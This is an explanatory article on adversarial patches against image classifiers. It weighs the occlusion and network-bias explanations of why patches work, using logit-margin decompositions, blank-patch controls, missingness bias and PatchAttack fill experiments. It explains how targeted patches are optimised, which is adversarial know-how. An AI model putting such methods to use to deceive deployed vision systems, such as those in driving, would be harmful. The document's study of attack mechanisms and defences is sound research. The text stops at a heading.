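# Do adversarial patches work by hiding the object or by exploiting what the network has learned? The experiments that separate the two explanations

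## What an adversarial patch is and the two explanations of its effect

An adversarial patch is a pattern that replaces a bounded region of an image and causes a neural network to misclassify the whole image. An attacker computes the pattern in advance, then either inserts it into an image file or prints it and places it where a camera will photograph it.

The best-known example comes from *Adversarial Patch* by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), who photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a standard image classifier, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a small printed sticker on the table beside the banana and took another photograph. VGG16 classified this one as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although a person looking at it still sees a banana.

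There are two explanations of why such patches work. The occlusion explanation is that a patch covers evidence for the right class. The network-bias explanation is that the patch's content triggers associations the network has learned, such as one between a certain texture or colour and a class. What the classifier computes and how Brown and colleagues made their sticker help explain why the two are hard to tell apart.

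### From pixels to a class

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the family of networks that includes VGG16. VGG16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The image first passes through thirteen convolutional layers. Each layer slides three-by-three filters over its input, computes a weighted sum at every position and sets negative sums to zero. Along the way, five pooling steps keep only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the grid from 224 positions on a side to 7. Early filters therefore respond to a few neighbouring pixels, while late filters respond to a large part of the picture. Three more layers combine the responses from all positions into 1,000 raw scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection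 on which Simonyan and Zisserman trained the network.

A raw score of this kind is a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit, and its confidence is that class's probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports a 110-layer network whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. A confidence of 99% for "toaster" means that the toaster logit is far above the others, but the network may be right less often than 99 times in 100.

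The source class is the class the network gives the unpatched image, here "banana". The target class is the one the attacker wants, here "toaster". The sum in the softmax formula cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the contest between the two classes depends only on the difference between their logits:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}}} = z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{source}}$$

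This difference is the margin, and it is positive when the target has a higher logit than the source. The published percentages put bounds on it. In the first photograph, "toaster" had at most 3% against 97% for "banana", so the margin was about −3.5 or lower. In the second, "banana" had at most 1% against 99% for "toaster", so the margin was about 4.6 or higher. The sticker therefore raised the margin by about eight units or more. The percentages don't show how much of that increase came from a lower banana logit and how much from a higher toaster logit.

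Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so with 1,000 classes it has 999 possible successes instead of one. A patch is universal if it works on many images and at many positions, rather than being made for a single image. The toaster sticker is targeted, and it is also universal, since Brown and colleagues computed it without reference to that table or banana.

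### How Brown and colleagues made the patch

Most earlier adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a network fail, spread a faint change over the whole image. The attacker could alter every pixel, but only by a tiny amount, so that a person would notice nothing. Brown and colleagues dropped the limit on the amount and limited the area instead. Inside the patch they replaced the original pixels completely. If $m$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $x$ the original image and $\delta$ an image that holds the patch content, then the patched image is

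$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term deletes whatever the photograph showed under the patch. The second term puts something new there. Every patch does both, and most of the difficulty in choosing between the two explanations comes from this formula.

To find the content, Brown and colleagues solved the following problem:

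$$\max_{p} \; J(p), \qquad \text{where} \quad J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l} \big[ \log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big) \big]$$

In this formula, $p$ is the patch, given as the colour values of its pixels, and $J(p)$ is its score, which the attacker tries to maximise. The target class is $\hat{y}$. The image $x$ comes from a training set $X$, the transformation $t$ (a rotation and a change of scale) from a distribution $T$, and the location $l$ from a distribution $L$ over positions in the image. The operator $A$ transforms the patch by $t$ and pastes it into $x$ at $l$. $\Pr(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the softmax probability of the target class for the resulting picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random draws. The attacker is therefore looking for the pixels that give "toaster" the highest average log-probability across scenes and patch positions.

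Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the procedure estimates it. At each step it draws a batch of images, positions, scales and rotations, pastes the current patch into each image, and runs the results through the network. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel of the patch to raise the average log-probability, and moves the pixels slightly in that direction. This is gradient ascent, though Brown and colleagues call it "gradient descent", which is equivalent if one minimises the negative of the objective. The network's weights stay fixed.

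The averaging comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which calls it Expectation over Transformation. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random distortions during the optimisation, which produced altered images that kept their effect. When they tested 1,000 images, each under 1,000 new random transformations, the network output the target class 96.4% of the time on average. They still penalised visible changes to the object. Brown and colleagues removed that penalty and also averaged over background images and positions, which makes their patch universal.

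Brown and colleagues optimised the printed sticker against five ImageNet classifiers at once, including VGG16, with full access to each network's weights. The banana photograph is therefore a test on a network that was used to make the patch. On a phone application that was not used to make it, the sticker worked only when it filled much of the picture. In the digital tests, a plain picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, did much worse than the optimised patch.

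Does this procedure favour one of the two routes to a higher margin? The objective itself does not. Differentiating the log-probability of the target with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{target}}}{\partial z_{\text{target}}} = 1 - p_{\text{target}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_{\text{target}}}{\partial z_{\text{source}}} = -\,p_{\text{source}}$$

For the banana photograph without the sticker, the first of these is at least 0.97 and the second is −0.97. So at the start, a small rise in the toaster logit has about the same effect as an equally small fall in the banana logit.

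The random positions matter more, because the patch's location is drawn independently of its pixels, so every candidate patch hides the same amount of the same objects on average. Gradient ascent can therefore improve only the patch's content, and any gain over the starting pixels must come from that content. Some unknown part of the finished patch's total effect may still come from what it hides. Attacks that also search for the best position don't have this restriction, because they can find the spot where covering does the most harm.

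### The two explanations at their strongest

The occlusion explanation starts from the fact that convolutional networks perform poorly when part of an object is blocked, even where people have no trouble. A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes from one another, and these may occupy very little of the picture. Speed-limit signs, for example, share their outline and colours and differ in their digits, so a patch over the digits removes the evidence that tells them apart. The source logit then drops, and another class can take the lead without any rise in its own logit. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats patch attacks as a form of partial occlusion, and the patch as a "maximally difficult" occluder because the attacker tunes both its position and its texture. There is some support for this view in *PatchAttack* (Yang,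 Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), which cites earlier work in which plain black rectangles caused misclassifications once a random search had found the right places for them. But a patch with a tuned texture does more than block part of the object, and if the attack succeeds because of that tuning, occlusion is at best a partial explanation.

The network-bias explanation is that the patch adds visual properties the network has learned to associate with the target class. Optimisation fills a small area with the properties that raise the target logit most, and the result need not look like a toaster to a person. The banana can stay in full view with its logit more or less intact, but the network still classifies the image as a toaster because the toaster logit has risen higher. This would explain why an attacker can choose the wrong class in advance. Yang and colleagues give the intuition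 that a patch of one uniform colour can remove information from an image but adds none, and a targeted attack needs something added. Brown and colleagues suggested a related mechanism, that the patch is far more salient to the network than real objects are.

The banana demonstration is weak evidence for network bias. The sticker lay beside the fruit rather than over it, but the demonstration is a single pair of photographs with no blank sticker for comparison.

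If learned associations are responsible, the next step is to identify what the network associates with the object. The usual candidates are three cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses "cue" for a property of the object and "feature" for what the network has learned, which is a useful distinction.

- Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, such as elephant skin. One bottle is an object, but Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles packed side by side as a texture.
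- Colour is the chromatic information in an image, apart from where it sits and what pattern it forms.
- Shape is the arrangement of contours. It includes the outline of the whole object (global shape) and the form of its parts (local shape).

The definition of colour and the division of shape into global and local follow *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025). Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks rely on texture more than global shape, while Burgert and colleagues find a heavier reliance on local shape. The network-bias explanation is compatible with either result, because a patch has little room for the outline of a whole object but can hold a texture, a colour or the contours of a part.

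### What depends on the answer

The two explanations imply different repairs. If patches work by occlusion, engineers should build networks that tolerate missing parts. Cosgrove and colleagues tested such a design. At each position in the image, it compares a model of the object with a model of everything else, and it ignores the positions where the second fits better. If patches work through learned associations, tolerating missing parts is not enough, because the evidence for the banana is still in the image. The network would have to be trained differently so that it learns different associations.

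The answer also determines whether a patch is useful for studying a network. A patch that only hides things can show which parts of a picture the network needs, but a grey square would show that too. A patch that works through its content carries information about what the network has learned. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) rely on this in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They generated patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies, noticed coloured circles in them, and guessed that pasting an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee might have the same effect, which it did. Their inference from the patches to the traffic light makes sense only if the patches worked through their content.

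Patches remain a practical problem, although the 2017 sticker and the networks it fooled are now old. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that still mislead object detectors after being printed and photographed. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) studied the effect of position, using universal patches that other researchers had published. One of these, with "plate" as its target class, measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. At random positions, it changed 39% of the answers that ResNet-50, another common classifier, had got right. The figure rose to 46% when they placed the patch where a second network detected an object with the highest confidence. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, reduced the 39% only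 to 36%.

These figures fit either explanation. The patch did more harm on top of the object, as expected if it works by hiding the object, but it also did a lot of harm at positions that nobody had chosen. Kimhi and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, so the percentages do not show how often the network answered "plate". They also did not paste a blank square of the same size into the same places for comparison.

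## What each explanation predicts, and why no control patch is neutral

A blank patch is a control patch of one uniform colour, with the same size and position as the adversarial patch. If it adds nothing to the image, any change it causes comes from covering the pixels beneath it, and any further change with the adversarial patch comes from that patch's content. The weak point of this comparison is the assumption that a blank patch adds nothing.

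### Splitting the change in margin

Let $m(x)$ be the margin on the image $x$ (a different $m$ from the mask in the patch formula). Let $x_p$ be the same image with the adversarial patch and $x_r$ the image with a blank patch in the same place. Then

$$\underbrace{m(x_p) - m(x)}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{m(x_r) - m(x)}_{\text{removal effect}} + \underbrace{m(x_p) - m(x_r)}_{\text{content effect}}$$

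The equation holds for every network, every image and every control patch, neutral or not, because $m(x_r)$ cancels.

Here is an invented example with three classes. Banana is the source, toaster is the target, and lemon is a bystander.

| Image | Banana logit | Toaster logit | Lemon logit | Margin | Toaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Blank patch on the banana | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 24% |
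| Adversarial patch on the banana | 4 | 9 | 2 | +5 | 99% |
| Adversarial patch beside the banana | 8 | 9 | 2 | +1 | 73% |
| Another adversarial patch beside the banana | 6 | 9 | 2 | +3 | 95% |

With the adversarial patch on the banana, the margin rises by 10 points, from −5 to +5. A blank patch alone raises it from −5 to −1, so 4 of those points come from removal and the other 6 come from the adversarial content.

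Suppose a blank patch beside the banana changes nothing, but the adversarial patch in the same place still raises the margin by 6 points. All 6 points then come from the patch's content, and they are enough to make the network answer "toaster" even though the whole banana is visible.

The last row is a warning about the source logit. The banana logit has dropped from 8 to 6 although nothing covers the banana. This can happen because the final layers combine evidence from the whole picture, and a pattern can count against one class as well as in favour of another. A lower source logit is therefore evidence of occlusion only if a blank patch in the same place lowers it too. It helps to split the content effect again, into a rise of the target and a fall of the source:

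$$m(x_p) - m(x_r) = \big[z_{\text{target}}(x_p) - z_{\text{target}}(x_r)\big] + \big[z_{\text{source}}(x_r) - z_{\text{source}}(x_p)\big]$$

In the last row the two brackets are 6 and 2, for a content effect of 8.

### Why probabilities mislead

Many experiments report only the target's probability, which in the example wrongly suggests that a blank patch resembles a toaster. The patch raises the probability of "toaster" from about 0.7% to about 24%, even though the toaster logit is 3 in both pictures. The toaster's term in the softmax denominator, $e^3$, stays at about 20, but the total drops from about 3,008 to about 82 because the banana's term collapses.

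The mistake is visible in the lemon's probability, which rises from about 0.25% to 9%. That is the same factor as the toaster's, roughly 37, whereas a patch with toaster-like content would have raised the toaster's probability relative to the lemon's. Researchers can make this check even if a system gives them only probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits. They cannot recover the logits themselves, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. It is therefore safest to compare the target with several unrelated classes.

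Another common score is the log-odds, $\log p - \log(1-p)$. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used it to measure a classifier's confidence. It doesn't solve the problem, since the toaster's log-odds rise from −5.0 to −1.1 under the blank patch, again because there is less evidence for the banana.

Success rates err in the other direction, by overstating the effect of the patch's content. With the blank patch on the banana, the banana class still has the highest logit, so the blank patch would count as a failure and the adversarial patch as a success. The whole effect would appear to come from content, although 4 of the 10 points came from covering the banana.

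### The two-by-two design

An experimenter can test the two explanations against each other by varying the patch's content and position separately. The patch is either blank or adversarial, and it lies either on the object or beside it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the other mechanism contributes nothing.

| Patch | Pure occlusion | Pure network bias |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, beside the object | No change | No change |
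| Blank, on the object | Source logit falls, margin rises | No change |
| Adversarial, beside the object | No change | Target logit rises, margin rises |
| Adversarial, on the object | Same rise as with the blank patch on the object | Same rise as with the adversarial patch beside it |

Attacks are usually demonstrated with an adversarial patch on the object, but this is the least useful of the four cases for telling the explanations apart, because both predict a higher margin. Their predictions differ for a blank patch on the object and for an adversarial patch beside it.

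The blank patch beside the object measures the effect of hiding background, which classifiers also use. If kitchen tables are evidence for bananas, a blank square covering part of the table will lower the banana logit a little. That drop is also a removal effect, and without this control an experimenter would attribute it to the adversarial patch's content.

Four measurements also make it possible to test whether the content effect depends on position. The difference is called the interaction:

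$$I = \big[m(\text{on}, p) - m(\text{on}, r)\big] - \big[m(\text{beside}, p) - m(\text{beside}, r)\big]$$

Here $p$ is again the adversarial patch and $r$ the blank one. If the adversarial patch beside the banana gives (8, 9, 2), the content effect is 6 in both places and $I$ is zero, so the effects of covering and content are additive.

Now suppose a single patch gives (4, 9, 2) on the banana and (6, 9, 2) beside it. The content effect is 6 on the banana and 8 beside it, so $I$ is −2. Beside the banana, the patch suppresses some of the banana evidence. On the banana, the blank patch has already removed that evidence, so there is less left to suppress. The two mechanisms overlap, so the size of each depends on which one the experimenter counts first.

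A positive interaction means that the content has a larger effect when the patch is on the object than when it is beside it. The patch's edges might join the banana's contours into a new shape, for example. Position could also produce the interaction, because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs and a network may give more weight to the middle. Pasting both patches at the same two positions in pictures without a banana would show how much of the interaction is due to position alone. Neither a positive nor a negative interaction favours one explanation over the other.

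### Does a blank patch only remove information?

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers can't remove part of an image without putting something in its place. A blank patch is a coloured square, and the network processes it like any other part of the image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies "missingness bias", the errors that arise when researchers imitate a feature's absence from the input ("missingness") with a substitute such as black pixels.

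Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then blacked out more and more squares and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. If black squares only removed information, the network should have made many kinds of mistakes, most of them related to what was still visible. But with half the squares black, its predictions were concentrated on a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. The predictions also changed quickly when the squares least important to the network's prediction were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original ones. VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, behaved similarly.

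For comparison, they used a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into squares, turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, and processes the tokens as a set. The set can be any size, so an experimenter can leave squares out instead of painting over them. The transformer mostly kept its original answers even when large parts of the image were missing, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. This is good evidence that the ResNet's errors came largely from the black squares rather than from lost information. However, the two networks also differ in other ways, and the transformer did better than the ResNet even with blacked-out pixels.

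The most dramatic results, with half the picture gone, exaggerate the problem for experiments with a single blank patch. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, the size Kimhi and colleagues used, has the area of about ten of these squares, and one solid square doesn't look much like a crossword. Jain and colleagues still found the bias with squares of up to 56 by 56 pixels, but it was weaker for very large squares.

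Another of their experiments is closer to a patch control. They blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs, leaving regions that belonged to other objects untouched, and compared the labels for those objects before and after. The ResNet changed these labels more often than the transformer did. Removing a person also removes context, since a skateboard is easier to recognise with somebody on it, but the transformer lost the same context.

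Because of missingness bias, a control meant to isolate occlusion can also produce the effect that the network-bias explanation describes. A network that classifies an image as "crossword puzzle" because it contains black squares is relying on a learned association between a pattern and a class.

How much this distorts the result depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose that a blank patch on the banana gives logits of 4 for banana, 3 for toaster and 6 for crossword. The network classifies the image as a crossword puzzle, so an untargeted attack has succeeded. Without the crossword's gain the banana would still have won, so it would be a mistake to conclude that hiding part of the banana was enough. The toaster logit minus the banana logit is −1, as it was in the earlier example. A targeted test that uses this margin therefore avoids the error when the blank patch favours a third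 class, but not when the patch's colour directly changes the toaster or banana logit.

When a network's score falls, it is hard to tell afterward whether the cause was unfamiliar input or lost information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined tests that delete pixels in order of importance and track the score as it falls. A comparison with random-order deletion showed that both causes contributed. Random deletion produces isolated pixels of a kind that photographs rarely contain, so it can lower the score a lot without removing what matters most.

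### Measuring and reducing the bias

More recent work gives a way to check a control before using it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a network gives each answer before and after the blacking-out. If $P_k$ is the share of untouched images that the network puts in class $k$, and $Q_k$ the share after parts of the images have gone black, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

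$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_k Q_k \log \frac{Q_k}{P_k}$$

The measure is zero when the shares are the same and grows when more answers fall in classes that used to be rare. An experimenter could compute it for each candidate blank patch. A value near zero would be reassuring but not conclusive, because individual errors can cancel out in the totals.

In one of their examples, a transformer that Sridhar and colleagues had trained on brain scans correctly classified a scan as "tumor", then switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Blacking out pixels can therefore bias transformers too. Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without changing the network by replacing its logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They chose the matrix $W$ and the list of constants $b$ to make the answers on partly black images match those on the untouched ones. The success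 of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a regular shift in the final scores. However, the correction can't be used to isolate a removal effect, because it is fitted to restore the original answer even where the black squares cover the tumour, so it would also undo the real effect of covering it.

Another option is to retrain the network. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet on images with half of the squares black, and black squares then changed its answers much less. *OASIC* (2026), a method for classifying partly hidden objects, uses a similar idea with grey. It trains several versions of a network on different amounts of artificial occlusion, puts a grey mask over the occluder at test time, and picks the version suited to the amount hidden. Each version did best when that amount was close to the maximum in its training. Grey can therefore become neutral for a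 network trained on a suitable amount of it. But a retrained network is a different network, and the adversarial patch may not work on it in the same way. Retraining is less necessary for transformers. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer trained with missing tokens behaved much like an ordinary one when they left tokens out, so an ordinary transformer gives a fairly direct measurement of a removal effect, though the measurement doesn't carry over to VGG16.

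### The choice of fill

If blank patches are not neutral, perhaps some other fill is. Five are common, and each has a different defect.

Black is easy to produce, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that it is often a bad stand-in for absence because black pixels are ordinary image content. A black square on a pale table adds strong edges and may resemble a screen or a shadow.

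Mean colour is the average over all training images, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey. Its brightness is typical, but a flat grey square is rare in photographs. Papers do not always make clear whether they used black or grey, because either can be called "zero". Yang and colleagues shifted their images so that zero meant grey, while Sridhar and colleagues used zero for black. Jain and colleagues found that the mean colour, a random colour for each image and random noise all gave results close to those for black.

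The mean colour of the covered region is a worse choice for this purpose. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of an image and found that a segment's own average hid less information than one colour used for every segment. On a banana, such a patch would be yellow and would preserve much of the colour evidence.

Blurring avoids hard edges, and it reduced the bias in the ResNet tests by Jain and colleagues. But it doesn't fully remove the object. The researchers could still roughly tell what an image showed after blurring all of it. A blurred control therefore understates the effect of removing the object.

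Inpainting means that a second network fills the gap with something plausible. Chang and colleagues give it a clear rationale. To find out what a classifier would answer without the region $r$, one should average its answers over everything that might have been there, given the rest of the picture:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

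Here $c$ is a class, $x_r$ the content of the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the image. When they masked random pixels in 1,000 photographs, filling the gaps with either of two inpainting networks left the correct class with a higher probability than mean colour, blur or noise did. This supports their view that crude fills do harm by being unnatural. For an adversarial patch, though, inpainting can restore the evidence it was meant to remove. Given the two ends of a banana, a good inpainting network will draw the middle.

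The banana example shows how these differences affect the decomposition. With the adversarial patch on the banana, the total change is 10. The logits for grey come from the earlier example, and all the logits are invented.

| Fill on the banana | Banana logit | Toaster logit | Removal effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Black | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Blurred | 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
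| Inpainted | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The adversarial patch and its effect on the network are identical in all four rows, but the choice of fill changes how that effect is explained. Someone who used black would report that the attack was mostly occlusion, while someone who used inpainting would report that it was almost entirely content. If a different fill increases the removal effect, the content effect falls by the same amount. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the same dependence in integrated gradients, a method that explains a network's answer by comparing the image with a reference image. The reference determines the total to be explained, and the way that total is divided also depends on which reference is chosen.

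Real measurements also vary with the fill. LIME switches regions of an image on and off to find the ones that matter for the network's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For the ResNet, the rankings from two colours agreed hardly more than two random rankings would. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared 40 ways of hiding parts of an image. When they replaced fills from other training images with inpainted ones, one of three well-known explanation methods fell from first place to last. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) also reports that the order of methods changed when the fill changed from blur to mean colour, though with mean colour none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The studies reviewed in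 *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) did not produce a fill that is best everywhere.

All of this concerns methods for explaining ordinary classifications, and none of it measures how much the choice of fill changes the split between occlusion and content effects for an adversarial patch. A sensible experiment would use several fills and report the range of results. If the content effect stays large under all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of fill. If it disappears under some, the experiment has not settled the question.

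One comparison that needs no fill uses two adversarial patches of the same size, one made for "toaster" and one for another class, each pasted at the same spot. Both cover the same pixels, and both look strange. If the toaster logit is much higher with the toaster patch, the difference must come from content. The other patch may itself lower the toaster logit, so it is better to average over patches for several other classes. This comparison tests whether content matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of covering those pixels.

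### Both explanations can be true at once

Under this decomposition, both explanations can apply to the same patch. In the example, covering contributes 4 points and content 6. Suppose the unpatched margin had been −7 instead of −5. Covering alone would bring it to −3 and content alone to −1, so the network would still classify the image as a banana either way. Together they bring it to +3. Both were necessary for that misclassification, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused it. It still makes sense to ask how large each effect is and whether either would be enough alone.

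Everyday occlusion also both hides part of an object and adds something new to the image. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) point out that real occluders are usually objects with their own shape and texture, so dropping parts of an image imitates them poorly. When they replaced parts of test images with pieces of other photographs, a modern convolutional network lost much more accuracy than a comparable transformer. A network can therefore fail on a half-hidden banana because of whatever is in front of it, as well as because half the banana is missing.

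The word "bias" in the network-bias explanation covers several claims. A content effect of 6 points could come from any of the following associations, and each needs its own test.

If the network associates the target with a texture, the patch should still work after an experimenter cuts it into pieces and rearranges them, as long as the pieces are large enough to preserve the fine pattern. If the network associates the target with a colour, a flat square of the patch's average colour, which is by definition a blank patch, should produce much of the effect. If it associates the target with a local part, such as the slots of a toaster, the patch should still work after a change of colour but not after a cut through the slots.

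The patch might also contain a pattern that raises the toaster logit but means nothing to people. If so, photographs of toasters, or of their surfaces and parts, should fail to reproduce the effect. Brown and colleagues found that a plain toaster picture worked poorly, which fits this possibility. Their result also fits a patch that packs more ordinary toaster features into the same space than a real toaster does.

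## Blank, coloured and textured patches compared

A direct way to test whether a patch's content matters is to keep the attack procedure the same and change only what fills the patch. The earliest work of this kind used plain rectangles. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) studied which ordinary changes to a picture, such as tilting it or covering part of it, make a classifier fail. To test covering, they set every pixel inside three rectangles to zero in photographs given to VGG-Face, a network that identifies people by their faces.

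They looked for harmful positions with Metropolis sampling, a random walk that spends most of its time where a chosen function is large. If $\theta$ stands for the corner coordinates of the three rectangles, the function is

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \big[1 - p_{\text{correct}}(\theta)\big] \cdot e^{-O(\theta)/\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the network gives the right name, $O$ is the number of covered pixels and $\sigma$ sets how heavily the search penalises large rectangles. Each step moves the corners a little at random. The algorithm accepts any move that raises $\pi$, and accepts a move that lowers $\pi$ with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. Over 1,000 steps, the rectangles tend to drift towards places where covering a small area lowers $p_{\text{correct}}$ a lot.

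Fairly small rectangles could change the name the network gave, and often one of them covered the nose. In one case the network identified the actor Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. The occlusion explanation fits this well, since a nose plausibly helps identify a person and a plain rectangle doesn't resemble anyone in particular. But Fawzi and Frossard showed only examples in which the rectangles had changed the label, and reported no success rate for the rectangles. They counted any wrong name, so their result applies only to untargeted attacks.

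### The three fills in PatchAttack

Yang and colleagues extended the idea to a comparison of fills. Their method, PatchAttack, uses only the probabilities a network outputs, without its weights or gradients, so it has to find good patches by trial and error. It does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a targeted attack with one-colour patches the reward is

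$$r = \ln p_{\text{target}} - \frac{A}{\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the covered area. For an untargeted attack, $\ln(1 - p_{\text{source}})$ replaces the first term. The program runs a new search for every image, so its patches are not universal.

Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of fill:

- Grey. The program places three rectangles of any size and shape, all in the mean colour of the training images.
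- Optimised colour. The program also chooses the red, green and blue values of each rectangle.
- Texture. The program places squares of a fixed size, for example 2% of the image each. For every square it picks a position in the photograph, one of 30 texture images for a class, and the part of that texture image to cut out. It adds squares one after another until the attack succeeds or it reaches a maximum number.

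### How the textures were made

The texture images come from Gram matrices, which summarise how the filters in one layer of a network respond to a picture. If $F_{ak}$ is the response of filter $a$ at position $k$, the entry for filters $a$ and $b$ is

$$G_{ab} = \sum_k F_{ak} F_{bk}$$

An entry in the matrix is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places. In a picture of a tiger, these might be a filter for orange and a filter for dark stripes. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so shuffling the positions doesn't change the matrix. It records which features occur together but not where they are, which makes it a reasonable description of a texture.

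Yang and colleagues ran ImageNet training photographs through VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a network's answer, to mask out everything irrelevant to the class. They then computed Gram matrices at four layers and joined them into one long list of numbers per photograph. For each class, a clustering algorithm sorted these lists into 30 groups and computed the centre of each group. For each centre, they started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels for 10,000 steps to bring its Gram matrices close to that centre. This produced a dictionary of 30,000 texture images.

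Brown and colleagues made the toaster sticker differently, by optimising it with the gradients of the networks it attacked. The dictionary contains statistics of ordinary photographs, computed with VGG19, and Yang and colleagues left VGG19 out of their main tests. If the textures work on other networks, those networks must have learned similar associations.

"Texture" only loosely describes what the dictionary contains. Some filters respond to colour, so the Gram matrices preserve the typical colours of a class. They also preserve small parts of objects. A filter in the deepest of the four layers responds to a region 84 pixels wide, while a square covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. Summing over positions scrambles the arrangement of these regions but not their contents, so a cut-out square could contain an eye or the edge of a fin. A successful textured patch is therefore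 evidence that content matters, but it doesn't show whether the useful cue was texture, colour or local shape. The textured patches also worked about as well on a network trained to rely less on texture, which is another reason not to take the name literally.

### What changed with the fill

Yang and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, the results were as follows.

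| Fill | Untargeted: accuracy left | Area covered | Targeted: images that reached the target | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 72.8% | – | 0.1% | – |
| Grey | 0.0% | 6.57% | not reported | – |
| Optimised colour | 0.0% | 5.41% | 25.9% | 18.45% |
| Texture, 2% squares | 0.3% | 3.10% | 97.6% | 7.80% |
| Texture, 4% squares | 0.3% | 5.06% | 99.7% | 9.97% |

Every fill worked in the untargeted attacks. Grey rectangles covering about one fifteenth of the picture reduced accuracy to zero, so a successful untargeted attack is not evidence that the patch's content matters, at least when the attacker can search for the best position on each image.

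Textured patches needed to cover less than half as much of the image as grey ones, but part of that saving comes from the size of the squares. A fixed square can't cover less than its own area, and when each square covered 4% of the image, the advantage over plain colour nearly disappeared. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, one-colour rectangles covered 4.11% of the image and the 4% textured squares covered 4.63%. The search method made a bigger difference than the fill. When Yang and colleagues used Fawzi and Frossard's random search to place grey rectangles on the same ResNet-50 task, the rectangles covered 18.05% of the image instead of 6.57%.

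The gap is much wider in the targeted attacks, and the margin helps explain why. If a blank patch only lowers the source logit, the margin rises by the same amount for every other class, and the class already in second place wins. The attacker can influence the result a little by also covering evidence for competing classes, but only in favour of classes that have some support in the rest of the picture, and a class chosen in advance will usually have very little.

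### Do one-colour patches only remove information?

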